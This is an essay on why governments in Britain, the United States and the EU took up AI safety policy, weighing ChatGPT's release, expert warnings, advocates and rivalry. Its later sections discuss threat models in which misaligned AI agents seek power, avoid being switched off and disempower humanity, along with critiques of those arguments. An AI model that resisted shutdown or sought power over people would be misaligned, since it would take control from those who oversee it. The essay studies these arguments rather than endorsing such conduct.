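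Officials' memories give a better idea of how ChatGPT mattered. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of people in and around the British government, most of them anonymously. In 2021 James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had joined Downing Street as an adviser, warned a group of MPs that AI models could carry someone else's politics, and they asked him, "What's AI?" Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Geoffrey Hinton told a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, that superintelligence posed huge risks. Hinton reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence might get people to do. In early 2023 Sam Altman played Rishi Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

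Ministers needed no theory of machine goals to understand such demonstrations, and they could try ChatGPT for themselves. Cheung (2025) likewise concludes in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach because policymakers perceived a crisis and heard it described as a threat to humanity.

However, ChatGPT's release can't explain what governments did before it. They published 24 national AI strategies in 2019, three times as many as in 2023. On 25 November 2022, five days before the release, China issued binding rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes (Tech Policy Press, *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*).

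### Eminent supporters

Officials who can't judge a technical argument may judge the people who make it, but endorsements from eminent people were not enough to make governments act. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders all signed the Puerto Rico letter in January 2015, yet 21 months later the White House still thought that long-term fears should have little impact on policy.

The signatories of 2023 had more relevant authority, since they included inventors of the technology and the heads of the companies selling it. British officials cited the experts' warning when they announced the summit eight days later. But new models had probably helped to persuade some of the experts, who then influenced ministers. Bengio had once doubted that machines could keep improving themselves, and the first appeal he signed in 2023 was for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

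American legislators also heard from these experts. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In the appendix, Leach labels eight witnesses as from the technology industry alone, including Altman, Amodei and executives of IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Another five, including Bengio, had present or past ties to the industry. The other eight were four academics, three media representatives and a state official. Leach's description of the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the industry is therefore too strong, but none of them spoke for a trade union or a civil rights group.

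Leach found that senators and industry witnesses shared three assumptions: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American AI would promote American values. Speakers tended to drop caveats when they repeated claims about AI's benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed a pause as unrealistic, comparing the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcers. These senators saw their task as governing something that was coming anyway. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so extinction was not their only subject.

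The study is limited because one person coded the transcripts, the quotations illustrate views without showing how common they were, and it covers one subcommittee rather than the whole Senate. Leach also writes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow development or limit the companies' power, although both had called for licensing in 2023.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also use Kingdon's model and treat ChatGPT as a focusing event, but they argue that it strengthened the largest technology companies. The hearings fit this view, since the companies that had caused the alarm were among the first that senators asked for advice. But this access did not produce legislation. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin traced 150 AI bills in Congress from 2017 to August 2025. Three passed, none of them about AI safety.

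### Advocates with proposals ready

If the advocates' years of preparation mattered, governments should have adopted proposals made before the event that prompted them to act. The EU did so in the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for rules on general-purpose AI since the Act's first draft, and France added such systems to the text six months before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT then helped to turn that addition into a separate set of rules with a higher tier for the most capable models. *Exploring known unknowns* is therefore only partly right to present ChatGPT as what forced legislators to write a new chapter.

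The British institute is a less clear case. According to TIME, in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford helped design the taskforce that preceded the institute and modelled it on Britain's vaccine taskforce. Clifford knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and later led the negotiations at Bletchley, so he fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur very well. But his model for the taskforce did not come from the literature on superintelligence.

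Advocates supplied the taskforce's new purpose. Between April and June 2023, ministers turned the taskforce, which already had £100 million, from spreading AI in businesses and public services towards safety research. If people had not spent years describing how AI might escape control, the government would probably have spent more of that money on the original plan.

Congress did not adopt the licensing scheme that advocates circulated there in April 2023, even though the proposal was ready at almost the ideal moment. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that campaigners asked for too much in the short time available. Rules against future dangers impose burdens immediately, but their benefits do not show for years. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens left some officials more alarmed than the evidence justified, which hurt the campaigners' credibility when tests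 of early models found limited risk. SB 1047 failed and left behind an organised opposition. The safety institutes met far less resistance, and Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting them.

Events in the two years since have weakened this advice. The Trump administration narrowed the American institute's remit within months, whereas the EU's binding rules for the largest models took effect on time. Leicht also concedes that his case for waiting depends on dangers growing gradually, with enough warning for governments to get another chance to act.

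### Existing powers and foreign rivals

Governments that already had suitable legal powers should have acted soonest, and the dates fit. *Exploring known unknowns* counts the days from ChatGPT's release to each response:

| Response | Days | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's action against ChatGPT | About 120 | EU data protection law |
| Biden's executive order | 334 | The Defense Production Act |
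| Agreement on the EU AI Act | 373 | A bill proposed in 2021 |

Congress had no bill close to passing and has still not enacted a general AI law. The powers available to a government also affected which danger it dealt with. Italy's data protection authority treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem because privacy was its job. The same product led to a safety institute in London, where a prime minister had money and the freedom to act.

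Biden's order, the G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration and two safety institutes all arrived between 30 October and 2 November 2023. ChatGPT's release 11 months earlier doesn't explain why they came so close together, but rivalry between governments does. The Bletchley summit gave other governments a deadline, and none of the large ones wanted to attend with nothing to announce. The Americans announced their institute a day before the British launched theirs.

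Imitation also spreads a way of seeing the problem. Ulnicane found that the work of the G7, the OECD and the British summit on generative AI concentrated on risks and neglected what the technology was for and how it would affect society.

But rivalry between countries slowed binding rules. At the Senate hearings, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia contrasted China's "state-driven approach" with Europe's emphasis on rights and America's on markets, and warned senators not to copy China. William Dally of Nvidia wanted them to weigh the dangers against preserving the American lead. A declaration or an institute brings a government prestige at little cost to its companies, but executives could tell ministers that a strict rule might make their companies lose customers.

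### Did the arguments get stronger?

Bostrom had made his full argument by 2014. Officials described it and set it aside in 2016, then founded institutes partly because of it in 2023. The argument hardly changed in that time, so it cannot by itself explain why governments responded so differently.

The evidence for one of its premises did change, however. The risk can be written as

risk = P(general AI within 20 years) × P(people lose control of it, if it arrives)

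In 2016 the White House called general AI very unlikely within 20 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave officials a good reason to think it was more likely to arrive soon. An official who raised that probability from 5% to 30%, but kept the same estimate of the chance that general AI would be dangerous if it arrived, would think the risk six times as large. Officials could therefore reasonably react to ChatGPT without having heard any new argument about machine goals.

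The probability that a more powerful system would seize control is harder to judge. ChatGPT did not show that one would, and Thorstad treats language models' understanding of morality as a reason to doubt that they would disastrously misread human instructions. Officials may have been right to revise their estimates of when general AI would arrive and still have learned little about how it would behave.

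*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) suggests that few members of Congress accept even the first step of the argument. If the argument had won on its merits, we would expect many to accept that step by now. The post used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, then OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took general AI. It names 21 members who took it seriously, or 4% of the 535 in Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Seven of them worried mainly about losing a race with China, so only 14 showed any sign of fearing the technology itself, and for some of those the signs were faint.

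These numbers are rough. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, who may have views they have never published. Language models give noisy scores on such scales. The author checked many of the quotations but only some of the scores, and found at least one small mistake. A reader who works in politics warned that some of the members who speak best about an issue vote against every bill on it. The count also predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

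Three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying machine learning in his seventies. Perhaps people who understand the technology find the argument about AI safety more convincing. But three people is a very small sample, and people who enjoy a subject also talk about it more.

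Changes of mind in Britain had little to do with the quality of the argument. Olson (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that in November 2025 Sunak, by then out of office, said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Nobody had refuted Bostrom's argument in the meantime. Olson calls this a considerable softening, but Sunak's government had not regulated frontier AI either.

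Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat. In November 2024 he told Keir Starmer's new cabinet how AI could transform the state. Ministers had just discovered how little money they had. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, told Dunn that the presentations made them think, "This is the way out of this problem." This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which a solution can exist before the problem it is attached to.

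### Has policy interest outrun the argument?

Thorstad argues that such widespread official concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking is not strong enough. He takes its clearest version from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who sets out six claims about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
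3. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on the support for the third and fourth claims. Some of that support is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning its values to the possible outcomes. Being switched off closes every option, so most such agents would avoid it.

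Thorstad replies that we learn little about which values are likely by counting the possible ones. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most of these options are terrible, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up man likely to choose one of them. Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with a huge set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter one of these states. Either engineers have an easy remedy, or the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

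This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to the worry that training might produce bad values for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen reward. Thorstad grants that this will happen to some degree.

Governments can also answer that they don't need to find the argument convincing. Leading scientists disagree, and officials are in no position to settle the matter. Suppose that a minister gives the worried experts a one-in-five chance of being right, that those experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and that everyone else puts it at zero. The minister should then act as if the probability were

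0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

which is far more than most governments would ignore for a danger of this size.

This reply has weaknesses too. The 2023 signatories volunteered, so they were not a random sample, and people who read the same books can make the same mistakes. Knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone an authority on what goals a superintelligence would have. A minister who followed the rule without limit would also have to fund a response to every alarming minority opinion. The rule works best when many distinguished experts are worried and the precaution is cheap.

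Most of the measures governments had adopted by 2024 cost little. They had paid for tests and research, signed a declaration, and required a few rich companies to assess their largest models. Expert disagreement is enough to justify measures like these. Thorstad's three examples of high concern are the Bletchley summit, a private donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. His objection is stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a ban would prevent enormous benefits if the worried experts are wrong.

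### Which causes were necessary?

| Level | What governments could not have done without | What helped | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | A published argument and an official who had met it | Famous supporters | High |
| Acceptance | Receptive people inside government | Progress in AI, expert warnings | High that ChatGPT was unnecessary |
| Institution | Visible progress in AI, and a leader with money to spend | Expert warnings, advocates, rivalry | Moderate |
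| Binding rule | A law or bill already in place | ChatGPT, for the rules on the largest models | High for the EU, low elsewhere |

The 2021 strategy shows that a government could accept the risk argument without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what persuaded the government. Dunn reports that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in 2019 and recruited scientists and technologists to work there. Cummings left ten months before the strategy came out, and nothing published shows that his recruits wrote its passage on non-aligned AI.

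No safety institute is older than ChatGPT, and by late 2024 the international network had ten members. But these were not ten independent decisions, since according to TIME the United States, Singapore and Japan were following Britain's example. This weakens the evidence that ChatGPT led governments to found the institutes. Britain's own decision might also have had to do with Sunak, who had lived in California, knew the technology industry, and became prime minister only five weeks before ChatGPT's release. A less interested prime minister might not have founded an institute, and most world leaders did not.

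The EU would almost certainly have adopted its rules for high-risk AI without ChatGPT, because the Commission had proposed them and member states had nearly agreed their position before ChatGPT was released. It is less certain that the EU would have adopted the duties on systemic risk, because Spain did not propose the top tier of rules until October 2023, when ChatGPT had made the models they cover famous and Britain was about to hold its summit.
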